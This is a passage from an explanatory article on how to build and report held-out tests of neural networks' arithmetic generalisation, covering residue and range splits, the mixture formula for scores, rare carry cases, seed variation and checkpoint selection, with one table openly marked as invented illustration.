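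Training on a wider range moves these limits outwards but makes predictions somewhat less precise. Naim and colleagues compared two six-layer models, one trained on coefficients from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the other on coefficients spread evenly from −5 to 5. On test coefficients with standard deviation 1, the first model's squared error was 0.00 and the second's was 0.02. With standard deviation 10, the errors were 50.35 and 15.07, so the wider range helped but still left a large error.

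Naim and colleagues suggested that the models memorise the largest and smallest values they have seen. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, give an explanation based on the models' design. A standard transformer normalises its internal result just before the output, which keeps that result within a bounded region. They prove that the prediction is then bounded too, whatever the input. So a transformer that has this step and outputs a real value cannot compute a+b for numbers of every size. The theorem does not establish where the limit lies, so a model's limit could in principle be far above its training range.

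To find out whether the limit was the only problem, they trained a second model without the final normalisation. Both models learned linear functions with x and the coefficients between −1 and 1. In the test, x stayed in this range while the coefficients were drawn from −s to s. The second column in the table shows the average squared value of f(x), calculated as 4s²/9.

| s | Always answering 0 | Standard transformer | Without final normalisation | Polynomial kernel method |
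|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.000009 | 0.000004 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 4.29 | 5.11 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 44.4 | 27.06 | 35.98 | 0.002 |

The model without the normalisation did no better on large coefficients, so the limit alone does not explain the failure. At s = 10, the standard transformer's error was 61% of the error from always answering 0. At s = 2 it was about 2%, still a thousand times the model's relative error on the training range. The same pattern appeared for polynomials up to degree 6.

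Naim and colleagues also tried dividing the values in each prompt by their overall scale and multiplying the prediction back afterwards. The failure persisted, even though this should keep the values within the familiar range. They identify a second possible cause in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each example contributes to the prediction. As the new x moved further outside the training range, the first layer relied on fewer examples, until it effectively used about two. Making the attention more even did not restore accuracy, either in a trained model or in new models trained that way, so the full cause is still uncertain.

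### Why a remainder is harder to extend than a sum

A range split is an easier test for addition, because a straight line that fits sums in one interval also fits them everywhere else. As a number increases, its remainder on division by 7 repeatedly climbs from 0 to 6 and drops back to 0. A ReLU network can follow these drops within its training range, but it has a limited number of bends and continues in a straight line after the last one, so a network of any size gives the wrong remainder for some whole numbers.

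Suppose a ReLU network perfectly learns the remainders of 0 to 79 when divided by 7. The remainder of 79 is 2. If the network's output keeps rising by 1 with each number after 79, it is right for 80 to 83, but it outputs 7 for 84, where the correct remainder is 0, and is wrong for every later number. It therefore gets 4 of the 20 numbers from 80 to 99 right. A tanh network whose output stays at 2 would be right only for 86 and 93 in that range.

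A network with built-in repeating waves could continue the pattern, but it would need almost exactly the right period. With a period of 7.01 instead of 7, the output would drift by at most 0.14 between 0 and 99, and rounding would remove the error. At around 350, the drift reaches half a unit and rounded answers start to go wrong. In a sum, however, a small error in the weights stays a small percentage of the answer at any size.

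The choice of input can remove the difficulty of generalising to a held-out range. If each number is encoded as one of seven points on a circle, like the roots of unity in Pushkin and colleagues' theorem, 80 and 3 have the same input because both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The held-out range then contains no new inputs, but only because the designer has built the period into the encoding.

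*Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether transformers can extend repeating patterns without such help. The inputs are tokens rather than real values, so the results are only indirect evidence here. In the main task, the model reads two repeating sequences of digits and adds them term by term modulo 10. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2 give 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5, and then the pattern repeats. Training covered periods from 4 to 14, except for pairs in which both periods were between 8 and 11.

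A three-layer transformer predicted 94.7% of digits correctly for pairs of periods it had trained on, 29.8% for pairs held out from the middle of the training range, and 22.6% for pairs with at least one period outside that range. With seven layers, these figures rose to 99.9%, 57.2% and 32.7%, so the extra layers helped more with the held-out middle pairs than with periods outside the range. The model had seen each period from 8 to 11 in other pairs, so its errors on the middle pairs come from combining the periods.

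Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer to compute sin(x) for x between −3π and 3π, three full cycles of the wave, with x written in decimal digits. The model did not continue the wave outside that interval, and neither did FANformer, a transformer variant designed to represent periodic patterns.

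## What does an unconstrained test set add?

An unconstrained test set measures how well a network adds in general. Its score averages the results on problems permitted in training and problems excluded from it. The permitted problems usually carry most of the weight, so the score doesn't separately measure how well the network adds numbers missing from training.

### The mixture formula

Let w be the share of test problems that the training rule permits. Then

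overall accuracy = w × accuracy on permitted problems + (1 − w) × accuracy on excluded problems.

When training excludes every sum in which either operand is 3 modulo 7, 7,396 of the 10,000 sums are permitted, so w = 0.7396. A network that gets every permitted sum right and every excluded sum wrong still scores 74% on an unconstrained test set. It would score 86% if training excluded the class for a only, and 64% if training limited both operands to the range 0 to 79. An unconstrained score therefore means little without w.

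The surest way to recover the two separate scores is to sort the test problems by the training rule and score each group. If a paper gives only the overall score and the score on permitted problems, a reader can rearrange the formula:

accuracy on excluded problems = (overall − w × permitted) / (1 − w).

With 80% accuracy overall and 99% on permitted sums, the estimated accuracy on excluded sums is 26%. This estimate is less precise than a direct count, because dividing by 0.2604 multiplies any sampling error in the overall score by almost four. For a test of 1,000 problems, the 95% margin of about 2.5 percentage points on the overall score becomes about 9.5 points on the estimate. Scoring the 260 or so excluded problems in the same test directly gives a margin of about 5 points.

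The overall score alone puts a lower bound on accuracy on the excluded sums. Permitted sums can contribute at most 74 percentage points, so a network that scores 90% overall must have answered at least 62% of the excluded sums correctly. A network that scores 73% may have answered none of them correctly.

### A wider test range

If training still uses the numbers from 0 to 99 without the barred class, but the researcher draws test operands from 0 to 999, there are a million possible test sums. The 7,396 sums permitted in training make up less than 1% of them.

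| Type of sum | Share of a 0–99 test | Share of a 0–999 test |
|---|---|---|
| Both operands below 100, neither in the barred class | 73.96% | 0.74% |
| Both operands below 100, at least one in the barred class | 26.04% | 0.26% |
| An operand above 99, neither in the barred class | none | 72.71% |
| An operand above 99, at least one in the barred class | none | 26.29% |

Widening the test's number range can reverse a comparison between two networks. Suppose network A correctly adds all numbers up to 99, including those in the barred class, but fails whenever an operand has three digits. Network B correctly adds numbers of up to three digits, but fails whenever an operand is in the barred class. A scores 100% and B 74% on the 0–99 test, but on the 0–999 test A scores 1% and B 73%.

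The reversal happens because the test range no longer matches the training range. If training also covered 0 to 999 without the held-out residue class, w would be 0.734, and the unconstrained score would mean almost the same as before.

### Overlap with training problems

An unconstrained test set can also contain the training problems. A network trained on all 7,396 permitted sums could get its 74% by memorising them.

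To prevent this, the researcher can keep a random fifth of the permitted sums, 1,479 of them, out of training and use only those for the permitted part of the test. Adding all 2,604 excluded sums gives a test of 4,083 problems, of which only 36% are permitted. A network that solves all the permitted sums and none of the excluded ones would now score 36% instead of 74%. The researcher can correct for this by scoring the two groups separately and combining the scores with the original w of 0.7396. Most of the held-back sums will still have their mirror in training, as in any random split.

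When a generator can produce too many problems to list, researchers can use probability to limit the overlap between training and test questions. In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) generated two million training questions for each type of school mathematics problem. They wrote the generator so that each training question had at most a 1 in 100 million chance of matching any given test question, which keeps the expected overlap to at most 2%. Comparing the finished questions would have missed some repeats, because the same question can be worded differently.

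The same method does not work for the running example. Each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a given sum, so 8,000 independent training draws would include any given test sum with a probability of about 55%. The researcher has to remove the repeats one by one, which is easy because all 10,000 sums are known.

### Hard cases that random sampling leaves out

The mixture formula applies to any group of problems, including rare ones. In column addition, the hardest problems are those where a carry travels a long way. They are rare because a column passes on an incoming carry only when its digits add up to 9, which happens in one column in ten. Among the running example's sums, 450 have a units column that produces a carry and a tens column that passes it on, as in 47+58. A network that failed only on these sums would still score 95.5%.

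Each additional column makes such a run ten times rarer. Even among random 100-digit sums, which have more than 90 places for a run to start, only about one in 24,000 has a carry that passes through six columns in a row.

The Neural GPU, a 2015 network design that repeatedly applies the same local operation along a number, is an early example of the problem. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained it on 20-digit numbers and found that it got more than 99% of much longer random sums entirely right. But most of their decimal models became unreliable when a carry had to travel more than six digits.

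They then trained one decimal addition model from 1,121 different random seeds and recorded the carry length at which each version's error rate passed 50%. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the versions and at least 33 for another 5.5%, with a maximum of 112. Random sums contain so few long carries that an ordinary test could hardly have distinguished these groups. Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the length of the training numbers, so models usually handled a carry of 20 digits but not one of 30.

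Random sampling also misses some very easy problems. Price and colleagues' multiplication models did well on random 100-digit numbers, but one model got 38 of the 100 products of two single digits wrong when each digit had many leading zeros.

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) trained a small transformer to sort four numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 9,999. The model sorted new random numbers perfectly, but got fewer than 10% right when the four numbers had one, two, three and four digits. Nine out of ten numbers in this range have four digits, so a random draw of four numbers produces four different lengths only about once in 57,000 draws. The model was also only about 70% accurate at comparing last digits when all the earlier digits were equal.

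Researchers can find such gaps by building tests around the rare cases. Lee and colleagues tested 20-digit addition with at least 500 sums for each length of the longest carry run. Their self-trained models stayed nearly perfect at every carry length when they wrote the answer's units digit first, but fell to 80% on the longest carries when they wrote answers in the usual order. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) found a sharper contrast in models whose input marked the position of each digit. Models using either order could add longer numbers when the carries were easy, but only those writing units first could do so when every sum had the longest possible carry.

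Models do not always fail on rare cases, though. Zhao and colleagues also tested addition on three-digit operands that produce the largest possible carry in every column. Accuracy was 99.99% with two operands, where such sums make up about 13% of random problems, and 95.17% with four, where they make up only about one in 9,400. The drop may reflect this rarity, or the greater difficulty of adding four numbers.

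A researcher can also add rare cases to the training data. The first model in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) failed on carries that run through several columns, so the researchers adjusted 60% of the training data to include rare cases more often. In six-digit questions, this raised the frequency of one such case from 0.0001% to 0.6%.

### Training on easier problems than the test

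In some tasks, researchers deliberately make the training problems easier than the test. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained transformers to add as many as 128 numbers modulo q, a calculation that matters for attacks on some newer encryption schemes. The sum of so many terms wraps round the modulus many times, and a transformer trained on uniformly random inputs learned almost nothing.

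They therefore put extra zeros into the training inputs. For each input, they chose at random how many positions to fill, filled those with random numbers and set the rest to zero. The test inputs remained uniformly random. The table shows results for modulus 257, where an answer counts as correct if it differs from the right remainder by no more than 0.5% of the modulus, or about 1.

| Training inputs | 16 terms | 128 terms |
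|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random, like the test | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Extra zeros, but full inputs the most common | 99.8% | 96.1% |
| Extra zeros, with every number of filled positions equally common | 99.7% | 92.7% |

The difference between the training and test inputs is a density shift. With 16 terms and the most successful mixture, about 15% of training inputs have every position filled at random, so any possible test input could also have appeared in training.

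Saxena and colleagues conclude that a moderate difference between training and test inputs works best. They attribute the gain to this difference rather than to any special role of zero. They got similar results when they filled the spare positions with another fixed number, such as 160 for modulus 257. They also found that models learned inputs with few non-zero terms before those with more.

Starting with such inputs has theoretical support. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves that in some conditions a two-layer network can learn the parity of many bits if it sees sparse inputs first. Fully connected networks trained on the same mixture in random order need more steps. However, Saxena and colleagues' transformers did at least as well with a fixed mixture as with easier examples first. For 128 terms modulo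 257, the mixture averaged 95.8% over eight runs, while the ordered version averaged 85.1% with much more variation.

Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, agree that training has to include easier problems, but they regard the change in inputs as a harmful side effect. They prove that

test loss − training loss ≥ ε(1 − 1/q)ᴺ − δ,

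where N is the number of terms, δ is an upper limit on the training loss and ε is a lower limit on the average loss for inputs that contain no zeros. The factor (1 − 1/q)ᴺ is the share of test inputs without zeros, which is 94% for 16 terms modulo 257. The result is the mixture formula again, applied to losses, with all the other test inputs counted as free of error.

The inequality shows what follows if a model does badly on inputs without zeros, but not that sparse training causes this. Such inputs make up about 14% of the training distribution for 16 terms, so a large loss on them would raise the training loss too. This limits the gap the inequality can guarantee to about six times the average loss over the training distribution. A model that has only memorised a small training set could still have a large gap, because its loss on new inputs from that distribution would be high.

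Kikuchi and colleagues' own method keeps the inputs uniformly random and makes some of the answers easier. For a randomly chosen fraction r of the training examples, the model has to give the total modulo Kq instead of modulo q. For example, if 16 numbers add up to 768, the total wraps round a modulus of 97 seven times and leaves 89. With K = 5, the modulus is 485 and the total wraps only once. With r = 0.4, the average number of wraps falls to about 68% of the usual number, close to the two-thirds that they calculate for Saxena and colleagues' method on long inputs. At test time, they use only the answer modulo q.

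They compared the two methods on uniformly random test inputs, this time counting only exact answers.

| Terms and modulus | Training examples | Auxiliary modulus | Extra zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 terms, modulo 257 | 100,000 | 93.0% | 11.8% |
| | 1 million | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| 64 terms, modulo 433 | 100,000 | 29.0% | 0.2% |
| | 1 million | 53.8% | 11.4% |

For 128 terms modulo 974,269, the auxiliary modulus brought 97.0% of answers within 5% of the modulus after training on a million examples. The method with extra zeros reached 9.5% with a million and 93.9% with ten million. (The paper's abstract gives the same percentages for 64 terms and a tenth of the data, which does not match its detailed results.)

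These scores for the older method are far below those that Saxena and colleagues report. With a million distinct examples and 128 terms modulo 257, they got 92.7% of answers within 0.5% of the modulus. In Kikuchi and colleagues' version, only 5.0% of answers were within 5% of the modulus. Saxena and colleagues went through the examples 100 times and Kikuchi and colleagues ten times, and the training settings differed in other ways. Models clearly learn faster with the auxiliary modulus under Kikuchi and colleagues' settings, but the comparison does not show that the older method needs more distinct examples.

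The ranking also depends on details of the network. Kikuchi and colleagues tried 16 variants on eight terms modulo 97. The auxiliary modulus did better in 14, and its scores varied less, from 14.2% to 92.5% compared with 0.9% to 98.5% for the method with extra zeros. But that method had the two highest scores, 97.2% and 98.5%, in variants where the auxiliary modulus reached only 17.5% and 14.2%. Kikuchi and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that the shift in inputs causes the older method's instability.

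Kikuchi and colleagues' models learned from uniformly random inputs, so a shift in the inputs cannot be essential, contrary to what Saxena and colleagues suggest. Kikuchi and colleagues' explanation, fewer wraps, cannot be complete either, because Saxena and colleagues' models still learned when spare positions were filled with 160. The average term modulo 257 is 128, so filling with 160 makes the total larger and adds wraps.

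### Density and support shifts measured separately

Saxena and colleagues changed only how often inputs occurred. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen measured density and support shifts in separate experiments on one task in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026). Their transformers received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a formula that produces them, such as sin(x)+x. The researchers listed about seven million distinct formulas with up to six operations, so they knew exactly which formulas training could contain.

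They described each formula by its behaviour, meaning the shape of its graph, and by its structure, meaning how its operations fit together. Each kind of description places the formulas in a space where similar ones lie close together.

For the density experiment, they drew three training sets of a million formulas each, one spread evenly over behaviours, one over structures, and one over both. They tested each model on 1,000 unseen formulas from each of the three distributions. The scores measure how often a single attempt gave the right output for all 1,000 inputs.

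| Training formulas spread over | Test: both | Test: behaviour | Test: structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

The model trained on varied behaviours had the highest score on its own distribution but lost about two-thirds of that score on the other two. The model trained on both kinds of variety scored about the same on all three.

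For the support experiment, Voigt and colleagues drew a boundary around the central 80% of formulas in each space. They trained models only on formulas inside the boundary, then tested them on unseen formulas inside and outside it.

| Boundary based on | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |

Unfamiliar behaviour made no difference to the score, while unfamiliar structure reduced it by about 30%. Larger models did better overall, but the gap for structure remained. The worst density shift therefore reduced the score more than either support shift, so a test set can be hard even when all its problems could have occurred in training.

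The experiment covers only short formulas with one variable, and the models wrote their answers without intermediate reasoning. Its two boundaries show that whether a problem counts as new depends on how the researcher describes it. A formula can have an unfamiliar graph but a familiar structure, just as the number 45 can be missing from training while both of its digits are present.

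## How should such a split be built and reported?

The researcher first has to decide what should be new to the model in the test, because a number can be new even when both of its digits are familiar. The worked example below uses the 10,000 sums to test whether a small transformer trained without any operand ending in 3 can still add numbers such as 13 and 43. The model starts from random weights and takes its input as digits, with every number padded to a fixed length, as in 49+07=056.

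### Choosing what to leave out

A test of generalisation to unseen pairs of units digits should use modulus 10, because holding out a class modulo 7 would leave every pair in training. Excluding operands that end in 3 from both positions removes 19 of the 100 pairs, namely 3+0 through 3+9 and their reversals.

The test should expose two shortcuts. A model might memorise whole sums and reuse them when the operands are swapped, or it might learn digit sums separately for each column. In the second case, it could add 3 and 5 in the tens column, after training on sums like 30+50, but not in the units column. If each number were a single token, the same rule would leave ten tokens untrained, so the researcher would exclude the class from one operand only.

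Before generating any data, the researcher should list what the rule leaves in training.

| Feature | Left in training |
|---|---|
| Digits | all ten |
| Numbers used as operands | 90 of 100 |
| 3 in the units place of an operand | never |
| 3 in the tens place of an operand | 9 numbers (30 to 39 without 33) |
| Pairs of units digits | 81 of 100 |
| Combinations of tens digits and incoming carry | all 200 |
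| Answers | all 199 |

The list also shows that permitted and excluded sums differ in difficulty. Of the 81 permitted pairs of units digits, 39 produce a carry (48%), compared with 6 of the 19 excluded pairs (32%). Excluding the final digit 9 instead would make the test much harder, because 17 of its 19 pairs produce a carry.

### Generating the sets

A generator that draws sums at random produces many repeats, and it may write the same sum as both 7+5 and 07+05. The program should therefore convert operands to numbers before it applies the split rule. It should also treat 12+30 and 30+12 as one item, so that no test sum appears in training with its operands swapped.

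The rule permits 8,100 sums and excludes 1,900. The program sets aside a fifth of each group for testing, which gives 1,620 permitted and 380 excluded sums. These 2,000 sums form the unconstrained set, which has the same 81:19 mix as the full table, so the overall score needs no reweighting. Of the remaining permitted sums, 6,000 go to training and 480 go to a validation set that the researcher may consult during development.

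```
d = 3                                  # final digit to exclude

for each unordered pair {a, b} from 0 to 99:
    label it EXCLUDED if a or b ends in d, otherwise PERMITTED
    label it DOUBLE if a = b

within each combination of labels:
    sort the pairs by hash(a, b)
    put the first 20% in TEST and the rest in POOL

VALID   = 480 permitted sums from POOL
MAIN    = the other 6,000 permitted sums in POOL
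CONTROL = MAIN, with 1,140 sums replaced by excluded sums from POOL

write each pair in both orders
check that no operand in MAIN ends in d
check that no pair in TEST or VALID occurs in MAIN or CONTROL

for each of 10 seeds:
    for each training set in (MAIN, CONTROL):
        train for a fixed number of steps
        score TEST-permitted, TEST-excluded and all of TEST
```

The two checks are worthwhile because even a small leak can change the result, as a few training problems with zero did in Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

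For a range split, the program replaces "ends in d" with "is above 79", and the natural mix becomes 64:36. The researcher can repeat the test with other cut-offs, such as 59 and 69.

### Splitting by a hash value

The pseudocode sorts pairs by a hash, a number computed from each pair. Hash values look random, but the same pair always gets the same value, so another researcher can reproduce the split exactly, and repeated copies of a sum stay together.

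Some published splits look like residue splits because they use the remainder of a hash value. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems. They reduce each solution to a template by replacing its numbers with 0 and renaming its variables, then hash the template. They train on templates whose hash leaves a remainder below 17 when divided by 23, and test on the rest.

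This is effectively a random split of templates, because the hash has no useful relation to the mathematics of the problem. It is stricter than a random split of problems, since no test template occurs in training, but it does not hold out any class of numbers. iGSM also uses the modulus 23 for an unrelated purpose. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains that all the arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21+18=16. Every value from 0 to 22 can occur in both training and test problems.

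Ye and colleagues test generalisation beyond the training distribution with a separate range split on the number of operations in a solution. In the medium version, models train on problems with up to 15 operations and are tested on problems with 20 to 23.

The same hash rule would put about 7,391 of the running example's 10,000 sums in training, almost the same number as the 7,396 left by a residue split that bars 3 modulo 7 from both operands. But the hash split holds out about a quarter of each number's sums, while the residue split holds out every sum that includes any of 14 numbers. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* proves a related result for random splits of modular addition tables. The probability that every row, column and answer class contains both training and held-out cases approaches 1 as the modulus grows.

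### Baselines and a control model

Simple programs show in advance which shortcuts the test can detect. Here are the scores they would get in the worked example.

| Program | Permitted test | Excluded test |
|---|---|---|
| Stored sums, with operands swapped if needed | 0% | 0% |
| Column lookup, separate table for each column | 100% | 0% |
| Column lookup, one table for both columns | 100% | 100% |

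Commutativity does not help the second program. A network that scores well on the excluded test must have applied something it learned from the tens column or from other digits.

The control model shows how well the same network does on these sums after training on similar ones. It also trains on 6,000 sums, made up of 60% of the permitted sums and 60% of the excluded ones, so 1,140 of them have an operand ending in 3. Both models are tested on the same sums.

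The training sets must be equal in size because a moderate difference can decide whether a network generalises. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a very small transformer on ab+cd modulo 10, with four one-digit inputs. Four of ten runs succeeded with 2,000 training examples, and all ten succeeded with 3,000. A control with extra data could therefore do better for reasons unrelated to the missing digit. In the worked example, the two training sets also contain nearly the same number of distinct sums, 3,033 and 3,030, counting a + b and b + a as one. The main model still trains on more permitted sums than the control, so it may do slightly better on the permitted test.

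Further controls can rule out other explanations. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained transformers on sums of up to 16 digits together with related tasks, such as subtraction, of up to 32 digits. The models could then add numbers longer than 16 digits. To check whether long inputs alone were responsible, the researchers replaced the related task with one that only copied the first operand, and the improvement disappeared.

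*Continuous Optimization for p-adic Models* (2026) uses a control that shuffles the input numbers with a fixed random permutation and leaves the labels unchanged, which breaks the link between a number's digits and its value. If a model in the worked example still scored well on excluded numbers after such a shuffle, that would point to a leak, because the digits would no longer indicate the numbers' values. The paper's main split divides the numbers from 0 to 3,599 so that each class modulo 36 has 60 members in training, 20 in validation and 20 in the test set, whereas a residue split holds out whole classes.

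### Repeating over seeds and classes

A random seed determines a network's starting weights, the order of its training examples and often which examples it gets. Changing the seed may greatly change scores outside the training range while hardly affecting scores within it. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained T5 language models on long sums. The models always reached 100% accuracy on lengths seen in training, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied by 20 to 40 percentage points when only the seed used to generate the training data changed.

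The starting weights also matter. Cai and colleagues used the same data in five runs, but the models still differed widely in how far they generalised to longer inputs. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) trained 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five data orders.

An average can hide this variation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low one, so the average could fall between them, where there were few runs. The researchers therefore also reported the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs.

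Ootani's study shows how a few runs can suggest an effect that is not there. The model has only 11,856 weights, so Ootani could retrain it hundreds of times. Three early findings did not hold up:

- **Processor threads.** Changing the number of threads alters only the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers. It seemed to move the success rate from 95% to 55%. Over 300 seeds, 74 runs succeeded with one thread and 81 with four.
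- **Graphics processor.** Training on a GPU seemed to cut success from 95% to 45%. Over 100 seeds, 85 runs succeeded on the GPU and 86 on an ordinary processor.
- **A task beyond the model.** With about 8% of the possible inputs in training, ab+cd modulo 10 failed in all ten runs. With 40%, the same model learned it almost perfectly.

Ootani attributes all three mistakes to seeds, but the third is of a different kind. All ten runs gave the same result, and only a change in the training conditions overturned the conclusion.

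Individual runs were less stable than the overall rates. Changing the number of threads reversed the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds, and changing the processor reversed it for 19 of 100. Ootani recommends reporting the thread count and processor, and comparing conditions seed by seed. Ten seeds still give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If seven of them succeed, the 95% interval is 40% to 89%.

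The researcher should also repeat the test with other excluded classes. Zeng and colleagues found middle digits easier than 0, 1 and 9, so a study that excluded only 5 could give a misleadingly good result. To remove one source of chance differences between digits, they made these comparisons without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. In the worked example, ten final digits, two training sets and ten seeds make 200 runs, which is feasible for a small model.

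### Choosing a checkpoint

If a researcher picks the learning rate or checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) that scores best on held-out sums ending in 3, those sums have in effect become training data. Their answers determined which weights the researcher kept, even though they did not change the weights directly.

Chance alone can then raise the score. Suppose 50 versions of a model each have a true accuracy of 50% on the excluded sums, and their errors are independent. On a test of 380 sums, the best version would score about 56% on average. The gain can be much larger if accuracy changes during training. When Nogueira and colleagues trained a model on numbers of up to 30 digits, its accuracy on 60-digit numbers ranged from 20% to 50% during training.

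*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to measure part of this effect. The researchers choose a checkpoint using half of the test items, then score it on both halves. Any advantage on the first half comes from using those items to choose the checkpoint. This check is incomplete for a residue split because both halves contain sums ending in 3. The researcher would still be choosing a checkpoint for how well it handles the missing digit.

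*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) calls it unsound to choose settings with test data. It recommends that researchers who report such results label the method "oracle" selection and limit access to the test data.

It is legitimate to choose a checkpoint using the permitted validation sums, but this may select the wrong one. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), generalisation on language tasks kept improving long after accuracy on familiar cases had levelled off, so early stopping greatly underestimated it. Nogueira and colleagues instead found that accuracy on longer numbers eventually fell while accuracy on familiar lengths stayed at 100%, and the timing of the fall varied widely between seeds.

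Another option is to use one excluded class while developing the model and report results on the other excluded classes. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) recommends separate validation and test sets for the generalisation split, and choosing models by accuracy rather than loss, because the loss on new cases can rise even as accuracy improves.

However, a single development class may be a poor guide to the rest. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compared selection methods on tasks with held-out combinations of attributes. Choosing by ordinary validation accuracy gave test scores 9.26 points below oracle selection on average. Choosing by accuracy on one held-out combination was slightly worse, at 9.97 points below.

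The simplest solution is to fix the number of training steps in advance and report the last checkpoint and the curve for the whole run. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) reports the first checkpoint above 95% separately from the best and final accuracy. It also counts relapses, where a later checkpoint falls back to 95% or below. Relapse counts matter because Ootani classifies runs by their best held-out accuracy, so a run that succeeded briefly and then collapsed would still count as a success.

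### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate what the worked example might produce for three excluded digits, with ten seeds per row. The last column counts runs that scored at least 95% on the excluded test.

| Excluded final digit | Model | Permitted | Excluded | Unconstrained | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | main | 99% | 98% | 99% | 10 of 10 |
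| | control | 98% | 98% | 98% | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | main | 99% | 61% | 92% | 6 of 10 |
| | control | 98% | 97% | 98% | 9 of 10 |
| 9 | main | 99% | 4% | 81% | 0 of 10 |
| | control | 98% | 70% | 93% | 2 of 10 |

When 5 is excluded from the units place in training, the main model does as well as the control. It can use 5 there without having seen it in that position, which a program with separate tables for each column could not do.

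If six of the ten runs with 3 excluded scored about 99% and four scored about 5%, the average of 61% is misleading because no run scored near it. The network can learn a rule that covers 3 from this training data, but it does not do so reliably. The 95% interval for the success rate is 31% to 83% with six successes and 60% to 98% with nine, so ten seeds are too few to establish a difference. The researcher should run more seeds before concluding anything about 3.

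With 9 excluded, the main model's unconstrained score of 81% comes almost entirely from permitted sums. The control reaches only 70% on the excluded test, so the excluded sums are hard even for a model trained with examples of them. The missing examples explain the 66-point gap between the two models, but not the control's errors. The researcher should also check whether the wrong answers follow a pattern. If most are 1 too low, the model is probably treating 9 as 8.

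### Testing a pretrained model

In the worked example, the researcher controls all of the network's training data. A pretrained language model's earlier training text almost certainly includes numbers ending in 3 and many sums that contain them, so leaving these numbers out of fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task) does not make them new to the model. Ye and colleagues trained their models from scratch for this reason. Even if the exact test problems are absent from a model's earlier data, that data may include the same problems with different numbers.

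A fine-tuning split can still measure whether new training carries over to numbers it did not use, provided the researcher scores the model on both the training and held-out numbers before fine-tuning and compares it with a control model afterwards. Cai and colleagues checked that the language model SmolLM-360M scored close to zero on their addition task, then fine-tuned copies saved at different points in its pretraining. The later copies generalised better to longer inputs, so pretraining can affect the result even when the model cannot do the task before fine-tuning.

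Unfamiliar notation makes earlier exposure less likely to help. Nogueira and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained T5 model on 1,000 sums in base 19, which is rare in ordinary text. The model got 97.6% of new sums right, while a model of the same design without pretraining got none. They conclude that pretraining helps in ways other than simple memorisation. Zeng and colleagues instead filtered digits and symbols out of the pretraining text, which left 45.1% of the documents.

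Researchers can also compare a model's performance across number ranges without fine-tuning. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, created GSM-Ranges from 100 school word problems with one- and two-digit numbers. They replaced the numbers at six levels, from numbers with the same number of digits up to numbers between 1 million and 10 million, and made 50 versions of each problem per level. In problems with multiplication, they enlarged only one of the numbers being multiplied.

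They also separated errors of reasoning from errors of calculation or copying. GPT-4o translated each wrong solution into a computer program that followed the same steps. If the program gave the right answer, they counted the reasoning as sound. In a manual check of 200 responses, this method classified 197 correctly.

| Model | Reasoning errors, same-length numbers | Reasoning errors, 1–10 million | Other errors, same-length numbers | Other errors, 1–10 million |
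|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% | 19.4% | 1.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Larger numbers led to more reasoning errors in the smaller models, although the problems required the same steps. The models could often produce correct reasoning if given repeated attempts. When the researchers let four of the models try each problem 48 times, the share of problems with at least one sound solution differed by no more than two percentage points between the lowest and highest levels.

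The same-length level also gives a rough check for memorised problems. Gemma 2 2B made reasoning errors on 18% of the original problems and 24.3% of the altered ones, which could mean that its training data included the originals. This evidence is weak because there were only 100 originals, and Llama 3.2 3B did slightly better on the altered versions.

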